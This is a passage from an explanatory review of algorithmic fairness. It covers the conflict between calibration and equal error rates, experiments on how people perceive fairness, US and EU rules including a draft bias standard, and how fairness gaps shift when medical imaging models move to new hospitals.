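The two comparisons that the employer used to defend its model contribute nothing to the total, so all of it comes from the other two. Elzayn and Goldin call the total an "unfairness budget", which is a little misleading because the two gaps point in opposite directions. Rejected applicants from A are more likely to be qualified than rejected applicants from B, which makes the model look harsh on A, but unqualified applicants from A are also more likely to be selected, which makes it look lenient. The identity adds these gaps together, so a large total does not mean that the model is biased against one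 particular group.

An uninformative score helps to explain why the identity holds. Suppose the employer gave all 2,000 applicants the same score, the overall base rate of 0.35. There would be no error imbalance. But 50% of A and 20% of B are qualified, so the score would be badly miscalibrated within groups, and the total would be 0.075. A better score explains some of the variation in who is qualified, and the total falls by the percentage explained. The employer's model explains 27% of that variation, so 73% of 0.075 remains, or 0.0545.

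If the employer halved the mean squared error, the total would halve too. Elzayn and Goldin therefore consider accuracy and fairness to be complements, although many people assume that a developer must trade one for the other. They are right about the total, but an individual gap can grow while the total shrinks. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel in the sums, so a small total does not guarantee that every gap is small. The identity also measures accuracy against recorded outcomes, so a model that perfectly predicted prejudiced supervisors' ratings would have a total of zero.

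Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS and three other common datasets, which cover income, credit and bank marketing. They trained four kinds of model on each, starting with one feature and adding more, and adjusted the scores to be globally calibrated. As the models became more accurate, the total fell almost exactly as predicted. Since the identity is a mathematical fact, this result mainly confirms that the adjustment worked and that the datasets were large enough.

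Their experiment with nine methods for making models fairer is more informative, because the identity does not determine how such methods divide the total between miscalibration and error imbalance. Methods that reduced one tended to increase the other. Most also made predictions less accurate, which increased the total. On COMPAS, when the researchers penalised a model for giving different average scores to Black and white defendants who reoffended, the gap in average scores among those who did not reoffend reversed.

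Some of the conflict comes from reducing outcomes to yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin constructed an imperfect prediction of a numerical outcome that meets both kinds of criterion even though the groups' averages differ. In a workplace version of their example, employees' output is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a model's only input is whether each person's output is above 50. It predicts 75 for everyone above and 25 for everyone below. Members of group A make up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half, output is unrelated to group.

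The average output is then 70 in A and 30 in B. Among people with a prediction of 75, the average output is 75 in both groups, so the prediction is calibrated. Two people with the same output always get the same prediction, so the errors are also balanced.

The conflict returns if the employer counts an output above 60 as success and selects everyone in the upper half. The true positive rate is 100% and the predictive value 80% in both groups, but the false positive rate is 64% in A and 2% in B. The false positive rates differ because most of the unsuccessful people in A have outputs between 50 and 60, while nearly all of those in B are in the lower half. The label "unsuccessful" covers both ranges, although the model treats people with the same output identically. This example assumes that group is irrelevant within each half, which will rarely be exactly true, but it shows that a coarse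 definition of the outcome can produce an error-rate gap.

### Whether near agreement is good enough

Few people would call a model unfair because its false positive rates for two groups were 15% and 17%. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) therefore examines what happens when the measures are allowed to differ slightly between groups. Suppose 50% of A and 40% of B are qualified. The employer could have true positive rates of 58% for A and 62% for B, predictive values of 77% and 73%, and false positive rates of 17% and 15%, so no measure differs by more than four points. With the original base rates of 50% and 20%, the same true positive rates and predictive values would give false positive rates of 17% and 6%.

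Bell and colleagues counted the arithmetically possible combinations of rates on a grid of whole percentages. The count rose from 3,640 when the measures had to match exactly to 199,314 when they could differ by up to ten points. The exact counts depend on the grid, but the increase shows that the impossibility depends heavily on requiring exact equality. With a five-point tolerance, many combinations were possible when base rates were less than 20 points apart, especially when they were near 50%.

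They also examined real data on Ukrainian and Portuguese students, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi patients and US residents. For each outcome and protected attribute, a program searched for a set of people to select that would nearly equalise both error rates and the predictive value between groups. It found one for at least some selection sizes in 29 of 32 cases. One failure involved a German exam in the Ukrainian data, where the outcome occurred for 27% of rural students and 9% of urban ones. But the program succeeded for a travel-time outcome in the US data, where base rates ranged from 49% to 69% across racial groups.

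These searches used the recorded outcomes, which an employer or bank does not have when it decides. They prove that a nearly fair selection exists, but a model may not be able to find it from the features. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a model is an open problem.

A tolerance in percentage points can also be too loose when an institution selects few people. Suppose the employer in the hiring example had only 112 interviews instead of 560, and selected a fifth as many people of each kind. The false positive rates would be 4% and 1%, within five points of each other, but an unqualified applicant from A would still be four times as likely to get an interview as one from the other group. ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS was largely about such a ratio. Whether near agreement is good enough therefore depends on whether differences or ratios matter.

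For equal selection rates and equal error rates, Smola and Smola proved a limit on what tolerance can achieve. In each group,

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates

If an employer allows five points for each gap on the right-hand side and base rates differ by 30 points, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most 33 points. A model that selects 60% of the qualified people must then select at least 27% of the unqualified ones. If base rates differ by only ten points, the limit is 100 points, which is no restriction. The employer therefore has to choose between larger gaps and a model that separates qualified from unqualified people poorly only when base rates differ substantially.

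### Why no finite list of criteria finds every difference

The problem so far has been that a model cannot pass every test. Smola and Smola prove that even when a model passes every criterion on a finite list, whatever the list, the groups can still differ in some other way. This is true even if their base rates are equal.

For example, suppose applicants are of four types, depending on whether they have experience and a certificate.

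| Type of applicant | Share of A | Share of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 40% | −0.15 |
| Experience only | 25% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Certificate only | 25% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Both | 25% | 40% | −0.15 |

In each group, half the applicants have experience and half have a certificate. A model that selects on experience alone, or on the certificate alone, selects half of each group. A model that requires both selects 25% of group A and 40% of group B, because more applicants in B have both.

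The last column can be treated as an arrow, or *vector*, with four coordinates:

δ = (−0.15, 0.15, 0.15, −0.15)

A criterion gives each type a number and compares the groups' averages. When the criterion is having a certificate, the numbers are v = (0, 0, 1, 1). Multiplying the matching coordinates of v and δ and adding the products gives 0.15 − 0.15 = 0, so the groups' averages are equal. Geometrically, this means that v and δ are at right angles. Each criterion is thus a direction, and it measures only the part of δ that lies along it.

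Doubling every number in v doubles the gap it gives, so a fair comparison of criteria requires arrows of the same length. Among arrows of length 1, the one that points in the same direction as δ gives the largest gap. Here that arrow is (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), and the gap is 0.3, the length of δ. Statisticians call this largest gap the *maximum mean discrepancy*.

Real features can take infinitely many values, so four coordinates are not enough. Smola and Smola use a *kernel*, a formula for how similar two people's features are, to represent each person as a vector that may have infinitely many coordinates. They average these vectors within each group and let δ be the difference between the averages. For test functions f of length at most 1,

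maximum mean discrepancy = largest value of (average of f in A − average of f in B) = length of δ

With a suitable kernel, this is zero only if the groups' features have exactly the same distribution.

To prove the theorem, suppose the groups satisfy every criterion on a finite list, so that each criterion is at right angles to δ. If the groups' data differ at all, δ has nonzero length, and the groups violate the criterion that points along δ. An auditor could add that criterion to the list, but other pairs of groups will satisfy the longer list and still differ. No finite list can rule out every difference when the data can take infinitely many values, although three well-chosen criteria would be enough if there were only four types of people, because the shares of the four types must add up to 100%.

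In practice, a short list of criteria can still account for most of the difference between groups. Smola and Smola chose criteria along the directions in which people varied most and measured how much of the squared discrepancy remained. On COMPAS, two criteria left about 10%. Reaching that level took 12 criteria for men and women in an income dataset, and 30 for white and non-white people in a California survey. But checking every feature's average was not enough. When they adjusted the groups so that all these averages matched exactly, a test based on the discrepancy could still tell the groups apart in all three datasets.

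Whether this theorem is about fairness depends on whether every difference between groups matters morally. Smola and Smola describe the remaining discrepancy as "residual unfairness" and conclude that no finite checklist can certify a model as fair. But a clinic with a perfect test also fails some criterion if illness is more common in one group, and few people would call the clinic unfair for that reason.

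Defenders of calibration have an especially strong reply, because Smola and Smola also prove that two groups can have the same base rate, the same distribution of calibrated scores and the same error rates at every threshold while their features still differ. For example, applicants in one group might more often have a diploma and applicants in the other more often have experience, with both predicting success equally well. Someone who thinks fairness concerns what a score means, or how often it is wrong, would have no objection to this difference. Smola and Smola concede that whether a difference matters for a particular decision depends on the application.

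The theorem also matters little to someone who cares only about a yes-or-no decision and a yes-or-no outcome. The decision and outcome have four possible combinations, and the base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate determine how often each occurs, so an auditor who compares those three rates has nothing left to compare. The theorem matters more when a company claims that its data or features are safe for any use. A list of passed tests cannot support that claim, because someone may later build a model that selects people along a direction nobody checked, as the employer who required both experience and a certificate did.

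It also gives auditors a reason to keep checking a model after it has passed. The problem with the bank that scored people by neighbourhood showed up only in a further comparison, among equally safe applicants. The reason to add that comparison was an argument that safe borrowers deserve loans, which could not have been derived from any measure of discrepancy.

### What would remove the conflict

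Better prediction would reduce the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. If the model's predictive value in the hiring example rose from 75% to 90% in both groups and the employer still found 60% of the qualified applicants, the false positive rates would fall from 20% and 5% to 6.7% and 1.7%. The ratio between the two rates would still be four to one, because each group's odds of being qualified would not have changed, but the employer would interview 47 unqualified people instead of 140.

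How far error rates can be equalised depends on the task, and *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) analyses three obstacles. First, some outcomes are partly unpredictable. If even the best possible rule is wrong about 20% of one group and 5% of another, equalising the error rates means being wrong about at least 20% of both. Second, small groups supply few examples to learn from. Than's theorem about this does not show that the groups' error rates must differ, because it only puts a lower limit of one quarter on their expected ratio, and equal rates have a ratio of one. Third, a model may be too simple to represent the pattern in one group. More data will not fix this, but a different model might.

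The other way to shrink the conflict is to reduce the gap in base rates. If better training raised the share of qualified applicants in B from 20% to 45%, the same true positive rate and predictive value would give false positive rates of 20% and 16%. Bell and colleagues similarly conclude that reducing the social inequalities behind base rates also makes it easier to build fair models. But an employer has little control over schools, and a court has to decide about defendants as they are now.

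Where neither change is possible, the remaining question is whether fairness requires both criteria. Hedden uses his coin example to argue that it does not require equal error rates. If that is right, the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is still true, but one of the conflicting criteria is not a requirement of fairness. On Hellman's view, unequal error rates are a reason for suspicion, so an auditor can use Chouldechova's formula to find out how much of the gap base rates explain, and then investigate the rest. On either view, the conflict does not show that the requirements of fairness contradict each other.

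Someone who thinks that people are owed both calibrated scores and equal error rates cannot avoid the conflict between them so easily. Dai and Xiao accept the conflict, arguing that values often conflict and are no less valid for it. They want developers to record whose idea of fairness each measure represents and how much inconsistency is acceptable. These records would let others inspect the compromise, but somebody still has to decide how much inconsistency to accept, and people harmed by false positives may decide differently from people harmed by false negatives.

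## Do people and institutions agree on what is fair?

When a model cannot meet every fairness criterion, somebody has to decide which one to give up. One proposal is to ask the people the model affects. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies of what people consider fair when an algorithm decides. The answers depended heavily on the task and on how the algorithm worked, and they also depended on the questions. Seven studies asked how fair a decision seemed, and 16 adapted questions that psychologists had written about human decision-makers. Nobody had a validated scale, meaning a set of questions that researchers had tested to confirm that it measures perceived fairness.

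This makes it hard to tell whether two studies disagree about people or only about wording. Five years later, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) still gives the lack of a standard method as one reason results do not generalise, even between studies of the same question. The evidence is also narrow, since 23 of the 39 studies took place in the United States alone, and only one each in South Korea and China.

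### Equal selection rates or equal error rates

*Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) reports the best-known experiment on this question. Each participant saw ten imaginary people, the true outcome for each, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms, then said which algorithm was more discriminatory and why. One hundred people judged predictions of crime, and another hundred judged predictions of skin cancer.

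A program worked out which of four criteria best explained each person's answers: equal selection rates, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates, or equal shares of mistakes among people marked positive. It started each criterion at a probability of 25% and updated the probabilities after every answer. Suppose each of a participant's answers is 60% likely for someone who cares about equal selection rates and 40% likely for anyone else. The probability that the participant cares about equal selection rates then rises to 33% after one answer and 85% after seven. The program also picked the questions that best separated the criteria, so 20 questions were enough, compared with at least 600 if they had been picked at random.

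Srivastava and colleagues had predicted that most people would want equal false positive or false negative rates in the crime task and equal accuracy in the cancer task. Instead, the program matched 80% of participants in the crime task and 73% in the cancer task to equal selection rates. Each of these matches had a probability above 80%.

But equal selection rates are also the easiest criterion to check by eye, because participants only have to count positive predictions, without looking at outcomes. The researchers therefore ran a small version of the study that displayed the gaps on all four criteria. The choices of 17 of 20 participants still matched equal selection rates for crime, but only 9 of 20 did for cancer, so the display may partly explain the earlier cancer result. Participants also never saw the harm this criterion can cause, such as a clinic turning away ill people to keep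 selection rates equal.

In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) made the trade-offs explicit and got a different result. They asked 502 people to compare two models for granting bail. Each model treated Black and white defendants equally in one way and unequally in another. In one comparison, the first model had equal false positive rates but was right more often about one race, while the second had equal accuracy but wrongly refused bail to 45% of one race and 24% of the other.

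In that comparison, between 54% and 57% of participants preferred equal false positive rates, and between 15% and 18% preferred equal accuracy. Some participants instead chose between equal false positive rates and equal chances of bail. When the unequal rates disadvantaged white defendants, 47% chose equal false positive rates and 16% chose equal chances of bail, which is close to the opposite of what Srivastava and colleagues found. When the unequal rates disadvantaged Black defendants, neither option had a clear lead.

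Differences in wording and pictures probably explain part of the conflict. Harrison and colleagues described a false positive as a defendant "mistakenly denied bail", which makes the harm obvious, and showed the rates in bar charts. Srivastava and colleagues used rows of coloured figures. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, an experiment with 80 people, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) found that the choice of chart alone significantly changed how fair a model seemed.

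People disagreed even when they saw the same charts. In nine of the 12 versions of the comparisons that Harrison and colleagues tested, neither model had a statistically significant lead, and at least 24% of participants preferred each one. Each version had only about 40 participants, so the study could have failed to detect a moderate majority, though it would have detected a consensus.

### How race and politics change the answer

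Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, used a task without error rates. Two people each ask for a loan of $50,000, and the loan officer has only $50,000 to lend. They told 200 Americans how often each applicant repays loans and asked them to rate three ways of dividing the money: equally, in proportion to the repayment rates, or all to the applicant with the higher rate. Each participant saw one of four pairs of rates.

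| Repayment rates | Equal split | Proportional split |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $25,000 and $25,000 | $26,190 and $23,810 |
| 70% and 40% | $25,000 and $25,000 | $31,818 and $18,182 |
| 90% and 10% | $25,000 and $25,000 | $45,000 and $5,000 |
| 100% and 20% | $25,000 and $25,000 | $41,667 and $8,333 |

Participants rated the proportional split fairer than the equal one for every pair. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the better borrower, but the difference was clear only for the first two pairs. Saxena and colleagues call the proportional split "calibrated fairness", but this differs from the calibration that Northpointe's defenders had in mind, which doesn't specify how to divide the money. A proportional split would also be an odd lending policy for a bank, since an applicant who repays one loan in ten would still get $5,000.

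A second experiment, with 1,800 new participants, added the applicants' races. Participants still favoured the proportional split in nearly every comparison, but race changed how they ranked the other two options. For the last two pairs, they thought giving everything to the better borrower was fairer than splitting the money equally when he was Black, but rated the two options about the same when he was white. None of the three rules depends on race, so participants were applying another idea of fairness, which Saxena and colleagues interpret as support for affirmative action. Self-interest is an unlikely explanation, as 74% of the participants were white.

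Self-interest did matter in two other studies reported by Starke and colleagues, in which people judged an algorithm to be fairer when it decided in their favour. Politics also matters, but mainly on one question, as Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) found in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*. They described to each of 1,193 US residents a hiring or bail algorithm that treated similar people alike whatever their group, favoured historically marginalised groups, or favoured historically privileged ones.

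In vignettes about hiring and bail decisions, participants of all political leanings liked equal treatment and disliked favouring the privileged, but they disagreed about favouring the marginalised. In hiring, liberals supported this about as much as equal treatment, while conservatives thought it as bad as favouring the privileged. In bail decisions the clearer split was by race, with white participants more opposed than others. These differences were statistically significant but small, accounting for only 2% or 3% of the variation in ratings. Participants therefore agreed a good deal, although "equal treatment" meant only that similar people were treated the same regardless of group, and nobody had to choose between calibration and equal error rates.

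### What people choose in four countries

Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024), in *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, surveyed 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the United States. Participants chose a fairness criterion for hiring, an art prize and an employee award. One option, which researchers rarely study, was to select equal numbers from each group, however many apply. If 800 men and 200 women apply for 100 jobs, this option gives 50 jobs to each sex, so a woman has a 25% chance and a man about 6%. Equal selection rates would give 80 jobs to men and 20 to women.

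Participants in France favoured equal numbers, those in China equal error rates, and those in Japan and the United States equal true positive rates alone. Preferences differed more by country than by sex or religion. These results come only from the 1,533 people who answered at least half of the comprehension questions correctly. Half of the Chinese and Japanese participants passed this test, but only 28% of the Americans and 24% of the French. Those who passed may differ between countries in education or patience as well as in their ideas of fairness, so the survey is stronger evidence that national differences exist than of what those differences are.

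A survey that asks for one favourite criterion may also miss what people want. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people without AI training to think aloud while assessing a credit-rating model. Participants could choose which features to check for unfairness, which measure to use for each and how large a gap to accept. They cared about many features that discrimination law does not cover. They used different measures for different features, set stricter limits than experts usually do, and often preferred to design their own measures. The sample is too small to show how common these views are.

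### What US and EU law ask for

Governments have to set rules without waiting for the public to agree on what is fair. The US four-fifths rule has spread from employment law, where it is a warning level, into research, where it has become a pass mark. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* calls the four-fifths ratio a general convention in fairness research. Boris Ruf, a researcher at the insurer AXA, says in Communications of the ACM's *Finding the Fairness in AI* that any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 would count as fair.

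Luo and colleagues mention another common standard, which allows a gap of at most ten percentage points between groups' selection rates. It is looser than the four-fifths rule when selection rates are low but stricter when they are high. For example, rates of 90% and 75% pass the four-fifths rule but fail this standard because they differ by 15 points.

The current US administration rejects disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate such liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. According to the order, the threat of liability pushes employers to consider race so that their workforces are racially balanced. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive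 federal money, and in 2026 the EEOC moved to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

The statute remains in force, however, and courts still hear these cases. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed job applicants aged 40 and over to pursue a collective claim that Workday's screening software had a disparate impact on them.

The European Union regulates how a company chooses its measure. Its AI Act treats systems for hiring, credit, education and welfare as high-risk and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes prEN 18283, a draft standard on bias that opened for public comment in October 2026. The draft acknowledges that a provider cannot optimise every measure at once. It asks the provider to

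1. identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights;
2. choose a measure for each risk and justify the choice;
3. set the tolerated error before testing; and
4. record all this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation.

Setting the tolerance in advance limits selective reporting, but the draft doesn't tell the company which measure to choose. The employer in the hiring example could pass by choosing equal true positive rates and justifying them by its duty to qualified applicants, while a competitor using the same model could fail because it chose equal selection rates. The draft also requires tests of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing what happens to people afterwards.

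Napolitano objects that applicants have no right to see the bias profile in advance, and that most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. These objections weaken the best argument for letting companies choose, which is that they would have to defend their choice, because at present they would have to defend it only to the authorities.

### Who sees an advertisement for a mechanic

Facebook's delivery of job advertisements can meet one reasonable-sounding standard of fairness and fail another. The campaign group Global Witness placed advertisements that did not target either sex. In France, women made up 93% of the people Facebook showed an advertisement for preschool teachers, and 6% of those it showed one for mechanics. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that this kind of delivery was discriminatory, and France's equalities regulator reached the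 same conclusion in October.

Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French decision. Napolitano reports that the company argued its algorithms only try to reach the people most interested in an advertisement, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. In statistical terms, the regulators compared men with women, while Meta wants to compare interested men with interested women. If equal numbers of men and women use Facebook, the impact ratio for the mechanic's job is 6 / 94, or 0.06, which is too low under any tolerance that has been proposed, but the same figures could be fair by Meta's standard.

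Whether they are depends on a number that the dispute has not settled. Suppose 2,000 users want to be mechanics and Facebook shows the ad to 1,000 of them, 940 men and 60 women.

| | If 120 of the 2,000 are women | If 200 of the 2,000 are women |
|---|---|---|
| Interested men who see it | 940 / 1,880 = 50% | 940 / 1,800 = 52% |
| Interested women who see it | 60 / 120 = 50% | 60 / 200 = 30% |
| Verdict on Meta's standard | Fair | Unfair |

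Meta's argument could fail even if it is fair to show people job ads that match their interests. If its algorithms judge interest by past clicks, they will tend to underestimate women's interest in jobs they seldom show to women. The comparison with a magazine is also weak, because anyone can buy a sports magazine and see its ads, but a woman on Facebook cannot know which vacancies it shows only to men.

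Even with better data, people could still disagree about what is fair. Someone may accept that only 6% of aspiring mechanics are women and still think that a company with Facebook's reach should tell both men and women about a vacancy, because people often become interested in a job by hearing about it.

### Whether disagreement makes fairness subjective

The dispute over Facebook is only partly about values, so it does not show that fairness is a matter of taste. People may disagree about whether a model is fair because they believe different facts, give different weights to the same harms, or mean different things by fairness. Researchers can separate these causes by varying one while holding the others constant.

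| What people may disagree about | In the hiring example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Are the supervisors' ratings accurate? | Give everyone the same credible evidence and see whether their verdicts converge. |
| Weights | How bad is it to miss a qualified applicant, compared with interviewing an unqualified one? | Ask people to rate each mistake and see whether the ratings predict their choices. |
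| Concepts | Does a fair employer have to make up for bad schools? | Find people who agree on the facts and the weights, and see whether they still disagree. |

*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 85 people, most of them with some technical training, about a system that detects cancer in patients of two races. Participants learned how accurate a model was when a hospital trained it on each race alone, for example 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B. They then rated three final systems: one that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that kept the gap.

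When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal accuracy in the final system. When the models' accuracy differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. That system clearly rated higher than one with 83% accuracy for both races, and its lead over one with 88% for both was less certain. This preference is strange, because 88% for both would help Race B and harm nobody. Perhaps participants did not believe such a system was possible, or took the separate models as a measure of what each race could expect.

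Participants' preferences also depended on how much training data each race had supplied. They more clearly favoured keeping the accuracy gap when the race with the less accurate model had supplied more data, which meant that a shortage of data could not explain the gap. They had no clear preference when that race had supplied less. The researchers changed only the facts they gave participants, so some of the disagreement in other studies may come from different guesses about why groups differ. The sample was unusual, though, because the researchers started with 380 people and excluded everyone who did not finish the survey or seemed inattentive.

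In a survey that Harrison and colleagues cite, about a fifth of people thought it fair for a tool that predicts reoffending to use race, but 42% did if this made the tool more accurate. Starke and colleagues describe an experiment by Nyarko and co-authors in which most people opposed using race and sex to assess defendants before trial. Support rose substantially when participants learned that this could lead to better outcomes for minorities. Many people who seem to object on principle may therefore be assuming that using this information would do harm.

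Lima and colleagues told some participants that employers or courts had long discriminated against marginalised groups, but this had no detectable effect on what they thought of any algorithm. The researchers suspect that people disagree about favouring the marginalised because they disagree about who is marginalised. Liberals did name more such groups, and in the bail study white participants were less likely to name racial minorities. But these are only correlations, and someone who dislikes affirmative action for other reasons may also be slower to call a group marginalised, especially just after judging an algorithm that favours such groups.

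Haider, Clifton and Yin (2024), in *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?*, tested whether people want to equalise whichever mistake does the most harm, which is how Deng and Varzi would choose a criterion. They asked 213 people about three settings: deciding which patients need intensive care, recognising the faces of medical staff, and detecting fraudulent rent payments. Participants could tell which mistakes were worse in each setting, but their choice of criterion barely changed between settings and had little to do with the risks they perceived. Either they were choosing on other grounds, or they did not see which criterion protected against which mistake.

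Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether the stakes affect how people weigh accuracy against equality. More people chose the most accurate of three algorithms when it predicted skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu. The researchers took this to mean that accuracy matters more than equality when lives are at stake. But the most accurate algorithm was correct for 89% of women and 99% of men, while the equal one was correct for 86% of both. Choosing equality would have made both sexes worse off, so the result is only weak evidence of how much people think one group should lose for the sake of another.

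None of these experiments isolates a disagreement about concepts, because none was limited to people who agree on the facts and the weights. The bail experiment hints at such a disagreement, since 39% of participants said at least one model was both hardly biased and hardly fair. One explained that wrongly refusing bail to 35% of each race was equal treatment but still too many mistakes. For this person, fairness also required accuracy, which comparisons between groups cannot measure. But confusion can look like a disagreement about concepts, as the failed comprehension tests in four countries suggest.

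If a careful study did find people who agreed about everything else but still disagreed about fairness, it would show that they had no common standard, and anyone who chose a measure for them would have to justify it to people who reject it. Some answers could still be better than others, because some of these people might be reasoning badly or favouring their own side. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects to this whole line of research on the related grounds that using surveys to choose between formulas assumes that people are good judges of what is actually fair. Agreement does not prove that a measure is fair either. Americans of every political leaning told Lima and colleagues that an algorithm should not favour the privileged, but it should not do so because of how this affects other applicants, and that reason would be just as good if half of those surveyed had approved of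 the favouritism.

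## Does a model found fair in one setting stay fair in another?

Even if everyone agreed on a measure of fairness, a model that passed a test once might fail it later. A test result describes the people in the test data, at the threshold the auditor used, in the years the data cover. A hospital or employer that buys the model will use it on other people, often years later. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the population a model was built or tested on and the population it is used on. Models often stay reasonably accurate through such a shift, but whether they stay fair is harder to predict, because the shift can harm one group more than another and create a gap between them.

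### How a change of setting opens a gap

A hypothetical model scores chest X-rays from 0 to 100 and flags everyone above 50 as ill. At the hospital where its developers built it, it flags 80% of ill men and 80% of ill women. A second hospital has a different X-ray machine, whose paler images lower every score by 10 points.

| | 100 ill men | 100 ill women |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 60 at the first hospital | 70 | 40 |
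| Score between 50 and 60 at the first hospital | 10 | 40 |
| Score below 50 at the first hospital | 20 | 20 |
| True positive rate at the first hospital | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate at the second hospital | 70% | 40% |

The model still puts patients in the same order, so any accuracy measure based on ranking would stay the same. But more of the women had scores just above the threshold, and the model now misses them. The second hospital could close the gap by lowering its threshold to 40, if its staff knew about the problem.

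A gap in error rates between groups can also appear when the model works as well as before and only the population has changed. In the earlier example, where a court detains everyone with a risk of at least 50%, the false positive rates were 33% and 11% because group A had 500 high-risk defendants and group B had 200. In a county where both groups had 500, both rates would be 33%. The court would fail a test of equal error rates in the first county and pass it in the second, although its risk estimates were correct in both.

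Differences in base rates can also make positive predictive values unequal. Suppose a hiring model has the same true and false positive rates for both groups wherever an employer uses it. Its positive predictive values will also match in a city where the same share of each group is qualified, but not in a city where the shares differ. A gap can therefore appear in a new setting even though the model is no worse at judging anyone, and an auditor who finds one has to work out what changed.

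### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

In 2021, Ding, Hardt and co-authors trained models on census survey data from single US states and tested them on other states. The effects on accuracy and fairness were hard to predict. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, asked the same question about medicine. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, one for every combination of

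- four tasks: recognising an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or an X-ray with nothing wrong;
- four ways of grouping patients: by age, race, sex, or race and sex together;
- six training methods, several of them designed to make models fairer;
- 12 choices of technical settings and three random starting points.

They then tested the models on other X-rays from Boston and on X-rays from Stanford, Bethesda, Alicante and Hanoi. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in how often a model missed illness.

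In Boston, with standard training, the rate at which a model missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Some of the methods for making models fairer closed this gap and kept about the same accuracy.

For each of the 16 pairs of task and grouping, Yang and colleagues then asked whether the models with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere. Accuracy in Boston predicted accuracy elsewhere in every case. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs by age, to −0.50, for a collapsed lung by race and sex. It was negative for five pairs, so a hospital elsewhere that chose the model that was fairest in Boston would tend to get one of the less fair models for its own patients. For three more pairs, the correlation was positive but below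 0.5. For the other eight, fairness in Boston was at least a moderate guide to fairness elsewhere, so testing fairness in one setting is an unreliable but still somewhat useful way to predict it in another.

The evidence about race is limited to one new site, because only the Boston and Stanford data recorded race. The researchers chose a new threshold for each dataset. A hospital may be unable to do this with a product it has bought, so gaps in ordinary use could be larger.

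One of their examples shows how a gap opens. They trained a model on X-rays from Stanford to recognise patients with nothing wrong and used it in Boston. A false positive here means calling an ill patient healthy. At Stanford the false positive rate for women was 0.1 points lower than for men, a difference small enough to be chance. In Boston the rate was 3.9 points higher than at Stanford for women and 0.8 points higher for men. For any two groups,

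new gap = old gap + change for the first group − change for the second group

so here the new gap should be

−0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.0

Yang and colleagues report 3.2 points, and the small difference may come from rounding or from the sign of the original gap. Nearly all of the new gap comes from the shift. The model got worse for both sexes but much worse for women, and a fairness test at Stanford could not have measured this decline.

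*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), the journal version of the study, reports statistically significant differences between sites for most groups, both in how common each condition was and in what the images looked like. This makes it hard to tell which difference caused a particular gap. The researchers also compared eight rules for choosing a model using Boston data alone. Picking the model whose internal calculations revealed least about patients' groups led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston.

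Later work supports the idea that thresholds are part of the problem. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two models on X-rays from a US research hospital and kept the same thresholds for patients at Stanford and in Hanoi. The models still ranked patients well, but one model went from flagging 42% of patients with fluid in the lungs to flagging under 1% at Stanford (one of 121). For other conditions, the models flagged a larger share of ill patients than before.

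*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports that moving models between datasets harmed their yes-or-no decisions much more than their rankings, although in that study the usual result was more false alarms. Both findings show that a fixed threshold can have very different effects at a new hospital, as in the example of the paler images, but neither compares groups of patients.

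Some differences in performance between groups do carry over to new settings. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* describes a model designed to detect weak hearts from chest scans. The model performed better for men than for women and best for patients aged 65 and over, and the pattern was similar at an outside hospital. A buyer who knew about this unequal performance from the first test could have planned for it.

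### Gaps that change over time

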